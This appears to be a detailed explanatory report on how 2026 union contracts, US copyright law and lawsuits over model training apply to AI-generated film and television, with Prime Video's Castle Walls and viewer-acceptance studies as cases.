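The union's 2023 deal didn't ban AI. In its FAQ on the deal, the union said it hadn't sought a general ban because federal labour law limits the subjects it can bargain over, and because a ban wouldn't bind companies that have no contract with the union.

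In 2026, people expected SAG-AFTRA to propose what Hollywood called a "Tilly Tax", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Under the tax, a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the producers wouldn't accept this because they still considered such performers hypothetical.

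The producers instead agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They declared that they don't intend to give a human role to a Synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value". If a producer wants to use one anyway, the process works roughly like this:

1. The producer notifies the union and bargains on a fixed schedule.
2. The producer has to show what the Synthetic adds compared with a human performer, and also compared with a digital replica of one.
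3. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, where damages may exceed what a human would have earned.

Safety is a poor excuse for using a Synthetic, because a digital replica of a real performer can do the same dangerous stunt. If the detective's landlord, a new character, falls from the third-floor window into the flood, the producer might argue that the fall is too dangerous for a person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that in such a case the union would ask why a replica couldn't do it. The replica can take the same fall, but somebody has to consent to its use and be paid.

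But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will itself deter studios. That depends on how they rate their chances in arbitration, which the first few awards will strongly influence. Suppose a human would have earned $50,000 in the role. The tax would have cost the producer $50,000 every time. If the producer expects a 30% chance of losing in arbitration and having to pay $100,000, the expected cost is $30,000, plus legal fees and the cost of delay. A cautious studio might still avoid the risk, but a determined one could find arbitration cheaper than the tax.

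The delay may be the better deterrent, especially for producers who chose AI for its speed. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. That hardly matters to a slow production such as *Fallout*, but Erwin's team prepared and filmed *Moses* in the same amount of time.

### Directors and crews

The DGA was the first union to negotiate AI terms, in 2023. Its 2026 contract renews the rule that studios can't use generative AI to do DGA members' work, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Studios must also tell a director during negotiations whether and how they will use AI on the project. A director who dislikes the plan can then turn down the job or ask for changes.

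The contract also gives directors control over generated footage. The DGA tells television directors in its guidance, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. This should cover the "digital second unit" in Amazon's job advertisement, so a studio couldn't generate landscapes for an episode and treat them as outside the director's responsibility.

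Control over footage doesn't protect the size of the crew, but the contract does create an employer-funded programme to improve members' skills. The Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios* describes the programme as training in AI.

Crew members have weaker protection. Under IATSE's 2024 contract, a producer can't require workers to write AI prompts if that would displace another worker the contract covers. The producer can still introduce AI tools and plan a production that needs fewer people. The Animation Guild's contract from the same year provides for notice and consultation but doesn't let artists veto the tools. Some members of the guild's own negotiating committee opposed the deal because they considered its AI terms too weak. Many visual effects artists work for outside companies with no union contract.

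### A generated crowd

Under the 2026 terms, the rules for crowds like those in *Moses* would depend on where the additional people came from.

If the artists copied the 20 extras on set, the copies would be digital replicas. Each extra would have to consent, even if the artists used ordinary footage instead of scans. In most cases, the studio would owe further payment for using the copies, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024). A producer who needs an extra for a week can't pay for one day of scanning and use the replica for the other days. Replicas also don't count towards the number of extras a production has to hire on union terms.

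If a model invented every face in the crowd, there would be no real performers who could consent or be owed a wage. The union might argue that the figures are Synthetics, which would require notice and bargaining. That argument seems weak for a soldier barely visible in the distance, because he hardly gives the impression of being a real performer. It is stronger for a man in the second row whose face fills part of the screen.

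Even then, a producer could use Erwin's defence of *Moses* and claim that there was never any money for 300 extras. The rule on Synthetics covers human roles that a human "would otherwise" perform, and the union would struggle to prove that the extras would have been hired unless an earlier budget or schedule included them.

The producer doesn't need new consent from the real actors in front of the crowd if nobody alters their performances. The director keeps control of the finished shot. The contracts don't protect the extras whom the producer never called, the people who would have dressed them, or the effects artists who would have built the crowd by conventional methods.

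### An animated series with human voices

Cheng described human voice talent for Amazon's three series, so their characters fall outside the rule on Synthetics. SAG-AFTRA explains in its FAQ that a digital character voiced by a live performer isn't a synthetic performer, but that the voice work still needs to be covered.

The voice actor consents by taking the job and is paid for the recording. If the studio clones the voice to generate extra lines, it is making a digital replica, because the definition includes voices as well as faces. The film and television contract would require the producer to get the actor's consent for that. SAG-AFTRA negotiates television animation separately, so the exact terms for a cartoon may differ.

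The film and television rules don't clearly cover generated voices for cartoon characters. A cartoon duck doesn't give the clear impression of being a human performer, so it fits the definition of a Synthetic poorly, even if a model has replaced the actor who would have voiced it. Any protection for that actor would have to come from the animation contract.

Designers and animators have much less say. If the studio has signed the Animation Guild's contract, it must pay them union wages and follow the notice and consultation rules. But it doesn't need their consent to use a model for inbetweening, and it owes nothing to an animator it didn't hire. If the studio hasn't signed, even those rules don't apply. Many animation writers also work under the Animation Guild's contract, so they can't rely on the WGA's rules about credit.

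An artist who designed the main character for an employer, as Loryn Brantz did, is usually in the weakest position. The union contracts for writers, actors and directors give a character designer no right to refuse.

### A model trained on old films

All three of the 2026 contracts have a new rule on licensing past work to train AI. The writers' version is quite narrow. A company must notify the union only if all of these conditions apply:

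- It grants a licence to a company with which it isn't affiliated.
- It receives compensation for the licence.
- The licence covers writing that falls under the union contract.
- The other company will use the writing to train a commercially available, public-facing generative AI system that creates new material.

The writers' union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". Writers can't refuse the licence and aren't guaranteed a share of the money. Nearly the same rule applies to actors' recorded performances. The Miami Herald reports that studios must also notify the DGA when they license a director's work.

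The WGA says in its summary that the rule covers scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts". The contract text mentions only "literary material", and the summary notes that the contract prevails where the two differ. A studio might therefore argue that it can license a finished film without notifying the writers. SAG-AFTRA's rule leaves less room for argument because it refers directly to pictures and soundtracks.

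Neither version does much about Amazon's own plans. AI Studio has trained models on films and series that Amazon MGM Studios owns. Here is how the rules for writers and actors would probably apply to that and to some other cases:

| What the studio does | Must it notify the unions? |
| --- | --- |
| Trains a private model for its own productions | No, because there is no outside licence |
| Lets AWS train a model that AWS sells to the public | Probably not, because AWS is also part of Amazon |
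| Pays an outside company to build a private model | No, because the model isn't public |
| Sells a licence to an outside company for a public video model | Yes |

A studio owned by a technology company therefore has an advantage. An independent studio would have to notify the unions before accepting money to let its films be used to improve a public video model. Amazon could probably do the same through AWS without notifying them. It is less clear whether Amazon would have to notify them if the model were Luma's, because AWS has invested in Luma and the clause doesn't specify how large a stake makes two companies affiliated.

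Actors regain some protection when the model produces something. If a model trained on old films generates a recognisable actor, the studio is using a replica, so it normally needs the actor's consent and must pay at least the daily rate. If the actor has died, the studio must ask the estate or another authorised representative, and it can turn to the union if it can't find either. The studio must also bargain with a performer when it deliberately uses one of their main facial features, such as their eyes or nose, to create a new face.

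None of this helps a cinematographer whose lighting, or a writer whose dialogue, was used to train the model, unless the output is similar enough to their work to raise a copyright claim. The unions haven't conceded that such training is lawful. In 2023, the WGA reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibits it. SAG-AFTRA said it kept the same right, although its contract didn't mention that right.

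### Kathleen Kennedy's group

Some people in Hollywood have also been looking for common ground outside the union contracts. Since November 2023, the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute have organised private meetings about AI for filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technologists. Rushfield (2026) made the talks public in *First Look* on August 20. A larger event that month had 120 participants and produced the group's first public statement.

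The group wants Hollywood to stop treating all AI as one thing, because "AI" can mean either a familiar post-production tool or a generated performance that replaces an actor. Its framework is meant to separate these uses. One category is "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed creative control over what the technology generates.

Google's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* seems to fit this category, since animators controlled the movement, but typing one sentence and accepting the first clip would not. The crowd in *Moses* is harder to place, because a director can control the shot's composition without directing any individual face. Whether or not the crowd fits, creative control doesn't protect the extras' jobs.

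The framework's level of support is unclear. Rushfield attended the meetings off the record and wasn't allowed to publish a full list of participants, but he says they included Oscar winners and senior studio executives. Those he names include the artist Refik Anadol, whose studio hosted the first meeting, and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. Lane pointed out that the big studios and the guilds are represented on the institute's board. This made the institute a neutral place to meet, but being represented on the board doesn't mean that a studio or guild endorses the framework.

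The framework is voluntary, so a union can't take a studio to arbitration for ignoring it, as it could for a breach of contract. The framework's principles would become enforceable only if they were added to a contract. The agreements for writers, actors and directors run until 2030. IATSE and the Animation Guild could negotiate this sooner, because their contracts expire in July 2027.

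## Who owns AI-assisted footage, and what were the models trained on?

Kathleen Kennedy's group sorts uses of AI by how much creative control people keep. US copyright protection depends on nearly the same thing, so a studio that keeps too little control may not own the copyright to what it releases.

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute it and make new works based on it, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explains. Much of what a studio sells is permission to do these things. If Amazon had no copyright in a series, a foreign broadcaster could copy it without paying, and a rival could make the sequel.

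Studios usually get their copyrights through contracts with writers, animators and effects artists. An AI system has no rights to hand over. It isn't an author under US law and can't enter into a contract, as the U.S. Copyright Office noted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

### The human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, spent years challenging this rule. He applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, stating that his AI system had created it autonomously, and the Copyright Office refused. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office that the law requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026.

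Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* argues that this essentially extends the rule to the whole country. That overstates the effect a little, because the justices didn't rule on the question and, as Morgan Lewis points out, could still take it up in another case.

Thaler's case is also a poor guide to a film made with AI. He named the machine as the author and gave up the argument that he was the author himself, which a studio would be very unlikely to do. Because he did, the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

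The Copyright Office's 2025 report is the most detailed guidance on that point. It relies on an old distinction between an idea, which anyone may use, and the way somebody expresses it. In 1884, the Supreme Court held that a photographer could be an author even though a machine had made the picture, because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume. By contrast, someone who commissions a sculpture doesn't become an author by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions. The Office thinks a person who types a prompt has an even weaker claim, because a client can at least oversee the sculptor's work.

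### One shot made three ways

If an artist only types a description of the flooded street that the tired detective sees from his office window, and a video model produces the clip, the clip probably has no copyright. The artist supplied the idea of a flooded street in the rain, but the model determined the shape of every shopfront.

In a similar test, the Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added instructions about light and focus. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood they had requested, and it showed an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time.

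In the Office's view, generating 25 streets and keeping the best one doesn't strengthen an artist's copyright claim, because each result is left to chance and copyright doesn't reward effort. Project Nara's agents could weaken Amazon's claim, because the Office sees less human control when software rewrites a prompt internally. An agent that turns a director's note into instructions for a video model does roughly that.

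If the artist draws the street by hand and gives the model the drawing, the drawing's copyright also covers whatever viewers can still recognise of it in the clip. In 2023, the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, a picture that an AI system had made from a drawing by the artist Kris Kashtanova. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that are still visible, such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of the roses, but not the lighting, shadows or realistic lips that the system added.

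The drawing does have to remain visible in the result. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, for which an AI app had repainted the applicant's photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the result didn't clearly show the photograph. A depth map or a rough 3D street could have the same problem, since the model keeps the positions of the buildings but generates their appearance. Fine-tuning on an artist's drawings is harder to classify because no single drawing goes into the shot. If viewers still recognise a character from those drawings, her design is probably protected.

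In the third version, a compositor puts the clip behind the filmed actor and repaints some of the water, and an editor trims the shot. The Copyright Office gives nearly the same example, saying that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds is copyrightable even if the effects and backgrounds are not copyrightable on their own.

| Part of the shot | What copyright probably covers |
| --- | --- |
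| Clip made from a written prompt | Nothing |
| Clip made from a prompt and a drawing | Whatever is still visible of the drawing |
| Areas an artist repainted or regenerated | The changes, if they are creative and the artist controlled them closely enough |
| Footage of the actor | All of it |
| The finished shot | The combination, but not the generated street by itself |

Anyone who copies the whole shot without permission therefore infringes Amazon's copyright, but a rival who copies only the street and puts it behind another actor might not. This hardly matters for a single background, because generating a new street would be easier.

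Ownership matters more as the share of footage generated from prompts grows. In a series made entirely from prompted clips, the studio could still own the script, the recorded voices and the editing, but other people might be free to reuse individual clips. Human editing can be enough for copyright to protect a film as a whole. South Korea has reportedly registered an AI-generated film on that basis.

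### Who disagrees with the Office

Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author of the result. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, objected to any rule that prompts could never be enough. The Office tied its conclusion to the technology available in January 2025, so it can still revise it. Video models now offer better control, and an artist who poses a character joint by joint has a much stronger claim to authorship than one who types a sentence.

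A case in Colorado could change when AI-assisted work qualifies for copyright. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney-generated parts from his claim and denied registration when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen says he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, choosing among hundreds of versions and editing the results, Romano Law reports. Of these points, the editing probably helps his argument most and the number of hours least.

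Allen asked the court in August 2025 for a judgment without a trial and filed a further brief in January 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The case was still pending on May 28, when the law firm Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed.

Children's series also need to protect their characters, since a character can be worth more than any single episode. Loryn Brantz created the Good Advice Cupcake long before Project Nara existed, so BuzzFeed's rights in the design don't depend on how much of the new series a model generates. Rights in a character invented by prompting are much less secure. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* that Tung Tung Sahur, a hugely popular internet character that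 looks like a cartoon stick, took seven prompts to make.

Do Big Studios, which makes the game *Steal a Brainrot*, wants a court to invalidate any copyright in the character. According to WNYC, Mementum has countersued for trademark rather than copyright infringement and hasn't tried to register a US copyright. A trademark protects a brand, so it may stop a rival from selling toys that buyers could mistake for the brand's own, but it is a poor substitute for copyright if someone copies an episode.

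### What a provenance record can prove

The registration rules explain why Cheng wants Nara to track human input. An applicant has to describe what the human author contributed and disclose AI-generated material unless there is very little of it. For a season with 400 AI shots, the applicant has to know which parts of which shots a model made. American owners also have to go through registration before they can enforce their rights in court.

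Knobbe Martens recommends thoroughly documenting human contributions when seeking copyright in AI-related work. For the flooded street, the record could show that an artist drew the street before the model generated it, that she marked the shop sign and had it redone, and that the detective was filmed with a camera. Amazon could use these dated files to answer a pirate who claimed that nobody owned the scene. A foreign broadcaster might want to see the same evidence before paying for the series.

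Keeping a record of the artist's work doesn't secure copyright if the artist had too little control over the footage. If the record shows only a one-sentence prompt and 25 attempts, it is evidence against Amazon, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask to see it. The Copyright Office or a court still has to decide whether the artist had enough control.

The record also cannot prove that the street is free of other people's rights. It may show that nobody on the production uploaded a picture of a rival's character, but the model's training data could have included that character.

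### Keeping new work out of other models

In February, Cheng called it essential to keep creators' work out of other AI models, according to Interaksyon, but Amazon hasn't explained how it will do this. TV Technology reported that the May announcement offered "complete provenance tracking for IP protection". Tracking can show that a drawing went to an outside company but can't stop that company from keeping it.

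Amazon could have its suppliers promise in a contract not to train on what they receive. It could also run their models on AWS servers that the suppliers can't access, which would be safer because it requires less trust. The February promise also covered only "other" AI models, and Amazon hasn't made clear whether it may train its own models on what creators in the fund produce.

Amazon trained those models on Amazon MGM's existing works. *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* describes all of Project Nara as trained this way, but the announcement makes that claim only about Amazon's own models, which work alongside video models from other companies. It is unclear whether Amazon trained its models from scratch. If it fine-tuned existing ones, they also depend on whatever data the original developers used.

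### The lawsuits over training and output

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States as of August 29, 2026. The main questions are whether a developer may copy protected works to train a model and whether the model's output infringes. Developers usually defend the training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, how much the purpose of the new use differs from that of the original and whether the copying harms the original's market.

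The main rulings so far concern text. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, lists three:

- Anthropic's training of a language model on books was fair use, but its library of pirated books was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion.
- Meta won a similar case, although the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use and blamed the result on poor lawyering.
- Ross, which had copied material from Thomson Reuters, lost. An appeals court heard arguments in June 2026.

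According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), judges are starting to agree that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours developers, but they disagree sharply about other issues.

Hollywood's main case is against Midjourney, whose image generator Jon Erwin's team used on *House of David*. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. They object to both the training and the pictures of their characters that subscribers can generate. According to *Disney and Universal Sue Midjourney*, the two studios want a court order to stop this and claim they are entitled to $150,000 per infringed image. The law sets that maximum per work, so a thousand pictures of Darth Vader wouldn't necessarily cost Midjourney a thousand times as much as one. Even so, 2,000 infringed works at the full rate would cost $300 million,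 which equals Midjourney's 2024 revenue.

The case was still under way in mid-August 2026, and the two sides had until August 19 to try private mediation. The case log in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Midjourney* lists no fair use ruling or settlement. Midjourney has agreed to hand over the datasets it used to train its video models, so the studios will be able to check what is in them.

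MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It argued that an online service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. If Midjourney won this point, it would still face the direct infringement claims.

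Another dispute in the case could affect any studio with its own AI unit. Midjourney wants the studios' internal AI records. It argues that if they train models on unlicensed work, even just for storyboards, this would show the practice is normal in the industry, according to Syzov (2026), in *Midjourney*. A magistrate judge allowed only limited requests in June, as Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* explains. But in August, the district judge questioned those limits, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). Amazon isn't one of the studios suing, but if it ever sued an AI company, the other side would have an obvious reason to request Nara's records.

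Companies that make video models also face lawsuits. In May 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against MiniMax over its Hailuo video generator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The ruling means only that the claims are plausible. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pictures, Suit Says* reported that a photography company has accused Runway and two others of training image generators on at least 100,000 of its car pictures.

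Disney also sent a cease-and-desist letter after ByteDance's Seedance generated a widely shared video of a fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise. Seedance 2.0 scored highest in Huang and colleagues' test for keeping a character's face consistent, but it is also among the riskier models for a studio to use.

### What this means for a studio that uses the models

A ruling against the training would mainly hurt the model's developer, not a studio that only uses the model. The studio might lose the tool, or pay more because the developer had to buy licences. If the tool were lost, Nara's provenance record would show which shots came from that model. Licensing is possible in principle, since Disney made a three-year agreement to let OpenAI's Sora use its characters. Deals like that also help the studios argue that unlicensed copying costs them money.

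The studio's own liability depends mostly on what appears on screen. If the model put a recognisable Batman in the flooded street, Amazon could infringe by releasing the shot, even if nobody had typed his name. For example, a freelance artist accused Hachette of using AI to make book covers based on copyrighted artwork, and a judge dismissed his claims for now because he hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art (Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*). Some AI suppliers promise to cover a customer's legal costs in such disputes, but Amazon hasn't disclosed whether Nara's suppliers do.

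As a studio, Amazon would benefit from a right to stop others from training AI models on its films, but as a cloud company and an investor in Luma, it would also benefit from a rule that lets developers train freely.

### The artists behind the library

Training on Amazon MGM's own library avoids most of these legal problems, because a copyright owner doesn't need fair use to copy its own films. But for material in those films that the studio only licensed, such as a song or a painting on a character's wall, the right to train depends on the contract.

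The artists' objection is about consent. Someone who painted backgrounds for a film in 1995 sold them to the studio when neither side was thinking about AI training. That artist usually has no copyright to enforce, and the new union rules on training don't give members a veto. The studio can therefore have the legal right to train on the work of people who never agreed to it and might have refused.

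Studios can reasonably reply that they have always reused what they own, by remaking films and hiring new artists to imitate an old style. But until recently they had to pay somebody to do the imitating, and a trained model may remove that job. This makes the artists' complaint stronger than a complaint about a remake.

An in-house model has one advantage over a model trained on strangers' pictures, since the studio at least paid for the original work. That advantage shrinks if the same shot also passes through an outside model. Amazon could go further without any change in the law by asking the artists before it trains on their work, or paying them when it does, much as studios pay writers and actors residuals for reuse. It doesn't appear to have announced either.

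## Has Prime Video released AI-made series, and do viewers accept them?

Ay Yapım, a large Turkish television company, has trained a video model on its own catalogue, much as Amazon did with its library. It used the model on *Castle Walls* (*Surlar* in Turkish), a historical drama about Alamut, a mountain fortress in what is now Iran. The series has two 15-minute episodes. Prime Video released it worldwide on August 12, 2026, according to the launch announcement in todotvnews (2026). A day later, Uçar (2026), in *Yapay zekalı ilk Türk dizisi "Castle Walls" yayında*, reported that it was out in Turkey but gave no separate date, so it most likely came out there on August 12 too.

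Barmack's October headline about a fully AI-made series refers to *Castle Walls*, not *Cupcake & Friends* or *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, the two series that remain from Amazon's beta.

### How the team made Castle Walls

AI Yapım, a subsidiary that Ay Yapım set up in Singapore, produced *Surlar*, according to Teknolojioku's *Dünyanın ilk tamamen yapay zekâ ile üretilen dizisi Surlar* (2026). Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, two experienced television writers, wrote the script. Artists then drew the characters and locations by hand, and the team used its own AI system for the storyboards. The team's video model, AYDNA, is a diffusion model.

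The team built the first episode slowly, shot by shot, with inpainting, which regenerates only a chosen part of a picture, as Google's tools did with Ada's hair. For the second episode, the team added newer generative tools. GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore* says that the episodes are about two years apart in AI development and that the difference is visible.

AI Yapım stresses that it trained AYDNA only on material its parent company had licensed. But AYDNA wasn't the only model involved. Uçar and Teknolojioku list these other products:

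| Task | Tools |
| --- | --- |
| Improving prompts and developing ideas | ChatGPT |
| Exploring the look of the series | Midjourney |
| Putting the characters into shots | Runway, Google's Nano Banana |
| Generating and finishing video | Veo, Kling, ComfyUI, Topaz |
| Voices and dubbing | Runway, ElevenLabs |

The launch announcement names none of them. Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney. Nobody has published how much of the footage came from AYDNA, so the claim about licensed data applies to the model but not necessarily to the series.

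AI Yapım also hasn't published a budget, a crew size or a production schedule. Ay Yapım announced the project in October 2025, about ten months before the release. That is a long gap for half an hour of drama, though it doesn't show how long production took.

### Was it fully AI-generated?

The launch announcement calls *Castle Walls* the first "fully AI-generated long-form television production" on a major global platform. Barmack's headline makes nearly the same claim, but his article is more accurate, saying only that AI did "much of the visual work".

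People wrote the script, drew the designs and made the creative decisions. According to the announcement, human voice artists dubbed the series in every language, and the acting performances weren't AI-generated. Teknolojioku also reports that real actors gave the performances, but it is unclear whether they were filmed or only had their voices recorded. If a model redrew footage of their faces or movements, the pictures didn't come from AI alone.

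It is also unclear how the voices were made. Uçar lists ElevenLabs, which makes software for generating and altering speech, under voices and dubbing. Human actors could still have recorded the lines, with the software changing the sound of their voices, but AI Yapım hasn't explained how it used the product.

*The New Threshold of Creative Labor*, a 2026 film journal article, gives *Castle Walls* as an example of "AI-assisted production". The article discusses the series as Ay Yapım announced it in 2025, but the term fits the finished version better than "fully AI-generated" does.

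Calling the series "long-form" is also a stretch, because the whole series is shorter than one episode of many dramas. The claim that it is the "first" covers only worldwide releases on a major global platform that include the United States, as JioStar had released its AI-generated *Mahabharat* the year before. Variety's *AI-Generated Turkish Series ‘Castle Walls’ Launches on Prime Video* (2026) cautiously described the series as "being touted" as a first.

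Calling the series fully AI-made gets AI Yapım headlines, while evidence of human work reassures other artists and helps with copyright. The press kit includes the hand-drawn sketches, which GamesBeat says are meant to document the human contribution.

### Amazon's part in the series

There is no sign that Albert Cheng's unit made *Castle Walls*, although GamesBeat's headline calls it Amazon's own first AI-generated series. The announcement credits eight producers and describes tools that AI Yapım built itself. It doesn't mention AI Studio, Project Nara or any other Amazon involvement in production, and Barmack describes Amazon only as having released the series.

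Amazon therefore appears to have been only the distributor. It hasn't disclosed what it paid or whether it paid anything in advance, so the release is weak evidence of how much Amazon was willing to risk. A streaming service can add a 30-minute series to its catalogue at little cost, and a failure would attract little attention.

*Castle Walls* shows that Prime Video will carry a series whose pictures are mostly AI-generated, a step beyond the AI shots in *House of David*. Barmack wrote that such a release would have been unthinkable not long ago, when Hollywood accepted AI for cleaning up a shot but not for making the entertainment itself. The series can't show whether Nara works, however.

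### The Çukur film and an actor's face

Amazon's next purchase from the same company, an AI-made film called *Çukur: Vartolu*, has caused more trouble. *Çukur*, a hit crime series about a family that runs a neighbourhood in Istanbul, aired on Turkish television from 2017 to 2021. One of its most popular characters was Vartolu Saadettin, played by Erkan Kolçak Köstendil, and the film is about his past. In October 2026, Maslak (2026) reported in *Çukur dizisi hayranlarına müjde! Vartolu Sadettin geri dönüyor!* that Prime Video had bought the worldwide rights. The film follows Vartolu from his childhood in eastern Turkey to a reckoning in Istanbul, according to Çağlayan (2026) in *Çukur Yapay Zekayla Buluştu*.

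A month later, after the trailer came out, Köstendil shared a picture of the AI version of Vartolu and criticised it, according to TGRT Haber's *Erkan Kolçak Köstendil Ay Yapım'ın yapay zeka karakterine tepki gösterdi* (2026). On November 15, Yasemin's *Habersiz yapay zeka kopyası kriz çıkardı* (2026) reported that the film, screened at the World AI Film Festival, had used a digital copy of him without his permission, and that the Turkish actors' union had also taken action. AI Yapım, which made the film, runs the festival's Turkish chapter.

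The dispute shows that licensing training data may not settle whether a company can use an actor's likeness. Ay Yapım produced *Çukur*, so it may have the right to train a model on the episodes, but that doesn't automatically give it the right to put Köstendil's face into a new film. The outcome will depend on his contract and on Turkish law. SAG-AFTRA's consent rule for copies of actors would help him, but nothing suggests that the union's contract covers the film.

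It is unclear whether the team used AYDNA to make the copy, or whether Amazon checked for the actor's consent before it bought the rights. Amazon could still ask for changes or decline to release the film. If it releases the film unchanged over the objections of the actor who made the character famous, Cheng's assurances about human performers will be harder to believe.

### What viewing figures can show

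Neither Amazon nor AI Yapım appears to have published viewing figures for *Castle Walls*, and critics haven't provided other evidence of how it was received. Much of the coverage repeats the launch announcement, in places word for word, as CEETV (2026) does. So there is no good evidence yet of whether people finished the first episode or went on to the second.

In March 2025, Amazon said that the first season of *House of David* had reached 22 million viewers in 17 days. The series was clearly popular, but its popularity is very weak evidence about whether viewers accept AI-made drama.

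Only 73 shots in the first season used generative AI. If each lasted four seconds, they would total less than five minutes of a season that runs for several hours. The rest of the season showed real actors, costumes and sets, along with ordinary visual effects.

The release dates are an even bigger problem, because none of the 22 million viewers could have seen the season's best-known AI shots during the 17 days that Amazon counted. Those shots are in the Goliath origin sequence in the sixth episode. Prime Video released three episodes on February 27 and then one a week, so the sixth came out on March 20, after the 17 days had ended.

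Many viewers also wouldn't have known about the AI, so they can hardly have accepted it. The figure does suggest that any AI shots in the early episodes didn't drive large numbers of people away. Season 2 had about five times as many AI shots and would be a better test, but it started on a separate subscription channel in one country. A smaller audience could just mean that fewer people had paid for the channel.

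Viewers may be less forgiving when they notice the use of AI. Religion Unplugged's critic complained about the execution of the AI in *The Old Stories: Moses*. This is only one review, but the critic was judging finished episodes, whereas fans condemned the fund's three series before anyone could watch them.

Amazon has the data to run a useful test of whether viewers accept *Castle Walls*. It could compare the share of viewers who finish the series with the share who finish a conventional drama of the same length and genre. But some people may have watched out of curiosity about AI, and they might not watch later AI-made series.

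### What people say, and what they notice

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). About 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The question wasn't about films. Some respondents may have been thinking of fake news footage or political speeches, and people who worry about those may not mind AI-made scenery in a drama.

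Their doubts about their ability are reasonable. In January 2026, Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a test in which about 1,000 people watched short clips, half real and half generated by Runway's model. They identified 57% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Runway sells the model, so it had an interest in a low score.

The result also applies only to single clips of a few seconds, and a series gives viewers many more chances to spot generated footage. Suppose a viewer judges each clip correctly 57% of the time and watches a scene of 40 clips that are either all real or all generated. If the judgements are independent and the viewer goes with the majority, they will judge the scene correctly about 80% of the time. In practice the judgements aren't independent, but a series also has cuts, where a change in a character's face can reveal that the footage is generated.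 Viewers who can't reliably identify a model's isolated clips could therefore still recognise 15 minutes of its footage as generated.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people. The researchers showed readers the same text and varied only what they said about its origin. Readers rated it about 6% lower on average when they believed that AI had been involved. A story that would have scored 4.0 out of 5 would get roughly 3.75.

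That penalty is small, and it may be different for television, where viewers also care about actors' faces and voices. But it means some of the dislike of AI-made work comes from knowing how it was made, and better pictures alone won't remove that part. The experiments also tested people who had agreed to read the text, so the ratings don't cover viewers who might see an AI label on a streaming service and decide not to watch.

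*Thanksgiving Day* shows how strong this resistance can be. The animated short, which Igor Alferov made with AI, won a festival for AI animation. The prize was a two-week run in American cinemas, among the advertisements and trailers before the main film. In February 2026, after complaints spread online, the cinema chain AMC said that it had played no part in the arrangement and wouldn't show the short.

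Most of the people who complained about *Thanksgiving Day* can't have seen it in a cinema, so they were mainly objecting to the use of AI rather than to the result. Their complaints don't show how many ordinary cinemagoers agreed with them. AMC also had little to lose by refusing the film, since nobody buys a ticket for the pre-show. Prime Video viewers choose what to play, so those who dislike AI can ignore *Castle Walls*, whereas a cinema audience would have had to sit through *Thanksgiving Day*.

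### What Prime Video tells viewers

Viewers can avoid AI-made series only if they know which ones they are. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a rule requiring labels on AI-made footage on Prime Video. People who follow the trade press knew how AI Yapım had made *Castle Walls*, and Jon Erwin has talked openly about *House of David*, but other viewers may not have read any of this.

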